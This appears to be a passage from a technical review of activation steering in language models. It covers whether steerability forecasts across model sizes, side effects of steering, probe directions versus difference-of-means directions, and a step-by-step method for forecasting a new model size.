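The closest result to a steering forecast across sizes is that A_lin in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.88 with ΔP in Qwen2.5-7B. A small model can therefore be used to screen for concepts worth trying in a large one. But the ranking doesn't predict how large the effects will be overall, because the correlation would be the same if every effect in the 7B model were half as large.

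Across the five Pythia sizes, the rank correlation between mean A_lin and mean ΔP is only 0.4, which could easily be chance. A_lin also works less well in small models. The correlation across concepts is 0.42 at 160M, compared with 0.86 at 6.9B.

Agreement among the training examples also predicts steerability. A steering vector is the average of many differences between pairs of activations. If two differences are (3, 4) and (3, −4), their mean is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each of them. If both are (3, 4), the mean matches them exactly. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering pushed the model the wrong way.

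Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), develops the same finding and suggests using agreement as a practical diagnostic. It uses the same 36 behaviours and the same model, Llama-2-7B-chat, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding. With only one model size, it also can't show whether agreement predicts differences between sizes.

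For features from a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary's weights are a weaker predictor of steerability. Khan and colleagues measured how closely each feature's decoder vector aligns with those of its 50 nearest neighbours. Features in crowded areas tended to need less strength to raise refusals, perhaps because adding one also adds some of its neighbours. The strongest rank correlation between crowding and strength needed was −0.55, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was −0.29 at the same layer of the 2B model and disappeared at that model's layer 24.

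The correlations were also weak in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.16 to −0.27. In Qwen3-8B, crowding helped predict whether a feature would work at all but not how much strength it needed. Predictions of the required strength for features left out of the fit explained almost none of the variation. Crowding can help researchers decide which features to test first, but they still need to test each one.

### From one behaviour to its side effects

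Steering towards one behaviour usually changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues measured this for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They steered with these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The slope of each score against steering strength measures how much steering towards one behaviour changes another.

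Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. One broad pattern explained about 64% of the variation, in which steering tended to make responses more elaborate or more terse and many other scores changed along with this.

Researchers often check for side effects by taking the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. In these three models, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and its best variant explained 23%. One reason is that two behaviours can affect each other in opposite ways. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite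 signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both signs correctly for these pairs.

Ong and colleagues instead use a steering vector for the behaviour being steered and a probe for the behaviour that might change. They learn from unsteered text how a change at the steering layer affects a later layer, then use the probe to read the result there.

A small example, which leaves out the step between layers, shows how this allows opposite signs. Suppose behaviour A has steering vector (1, 0) and probe (1, 0), while behaviour B has steering vector (−1, −2) and probe (1, −2). Each vector raises its own probe's score. Steering towards A raises B's score by 1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 1, but steering towards B changes A's score by (−1) × 1 + (−2) × 0 = −1.

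This method predicted the right direction for 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. That makes it useful for deciding what to test before deployment, but at least one in five were in the opposite direction from the prediction.

The forecast starts from a vector that already works, so it can't show whether steering will succeed in a new model. It also doesn't cover how side effects change with model size. The range of usable steering strengths differed so much across models that Ong and colleagues compared effect sizes only within each model.

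### Why a probe forecast is not a steering forecast

The size law for probes would be more useful if a better probe meant stronger steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tests whether probing and steering work best along the same direction. It covers truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

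A probe and a steering vector can differ because a probe should give less weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose the means of two groups of prompts differ by 1 on each of two coordinates. Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. A steering vector computed as the difference of means is (1, 1), but the probe direction that best separates the groups is (1/9, 1), which relies mostly on the second coordinate. If the model's behaviour depends on the first coordinate, a step of length 1 changes that coordinate by 0.71 along the steering vector but by only 0.11 along the probe direction.

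Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, they measured each one's steering effect at the strength where it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

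In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, though, steering near the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means. Repeating the comparison at ten depths gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 cases.

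Using the probe direction weakens steering more for some concepts than for others. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts.

The two kinds of direction also transferred differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while a transferred steering vector had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector. The vector lost more than the probe in 11 of 12 cases, although most cases were inconclusive by the researchers' preset cut-offs. Each pair combined models from different families, so the results don't show how well a vector transfers between sizes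 within a family.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a more extreme case. They asked Gemma-2-2B-Instruct about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe perfectly separated the two kinds of question from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Steering along the difference between the two groups' mean activations made it refuse less often, the opposite of what a user would want.

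They also built one direction for detecting invented names and another for refusing, using the model's output weights for words typical of each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12, an angle of about 83°. On a separate set of questions, turning the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. The model falsely refused one of 55 real questions.

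Galeone and colleagues found that this angle doesn't work as a test of steerability. The cosine similarity was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, even though Llama-3.2-1B refused to answer questions about invented things and Gemma usually made up an answer.

Cosine similarity did not predict how differently two sizes of Gemma-2 would respond to the same steering. The 2B and 9B models had almost the same similarity, about 0.13, but the 9B model resisted steering that worked on the 2B. The paper gives no success rates for the 9B model. The 9B may simply have needed a different strength, since the best strengths for the other models ranged from 1 to 15 in raw units.

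A good probe can still be a useful hint that steering will work, as the results of Gupta, Zhang and colleagues on misleading cues suggest. But the size law gives the error of a probe that can use whatever separates the examples best, while most steering studies use the difference of means. The probe can improve smoothly with model size even if the effect of steering with the difference of means rises and falls.

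### How to forecast a new size

A team that has steered several models in a family and wants to know what to expect from a larger one can take these steps, which follow from the tests above.

1. **Fix the measure.** Choose the concepts, prompts, score and acceptable damage to the text before looking at the results. Select the layer and strength separately for each model on held-out data.

2. **Measure at least four smaller sizes.** In Qwen2.5, the slope of the probe law settled only once the fit covered about four models and a tenfold range of sizes. Steering results are more scattered, so they will probably need more. The models should share a recipe as far as possible, and chat models should be forecast from chat models.

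3. **Hold out the largest measured model.** Predict it from the others, write the prediction down, and only then compare. Do the same for the next size down if enough models remain. One correct prediction could be luck, so make a separate prediction for each concept, and resample the concepts to see how stable the result is.

4. **Compare with simple rules.** A forecast should have a smaller average miss than both repeating the nearest size and using the family mean. If it doesn't, use whichever simple rule did better.

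5. **Give a range.** Past misses show how wide it should be. If there are too few of them, the spread between sizes gives a rough guide.

For concept steering in Qwen3, that spread is large. The five average effects have a mean of 12.0 and a standard deviation of 3.95. If a new size varies around the same mean in the same way, the 95% range for its effect is

12.0 ± 2.78 × 3.95 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 12.0 ± 12.0

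where 2.78 is the multiplier for a sample of five. The forecast therefore runs from no effect to twice the average, which is too wide for almost any decision.

Once the new model is available, measuring its steerability directly is usually better than forecasting it. The main Qwen3 analysis uses 2,160 steered prompts per model, not counting the controls, and requires no training. Direct measurement is essential if the forecast range includes both success and failure, if the forecasting method failed on the held-out model, or if the new model has a different kind of chat training, distillation or architecture.

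Before the model exists, a team may have only a forecast to plan with. The size law is good enough for planning a probe with plenty of labels. Steering plans are safer if they include a new search over layers and strengths and don't depend on the old result carrying over.
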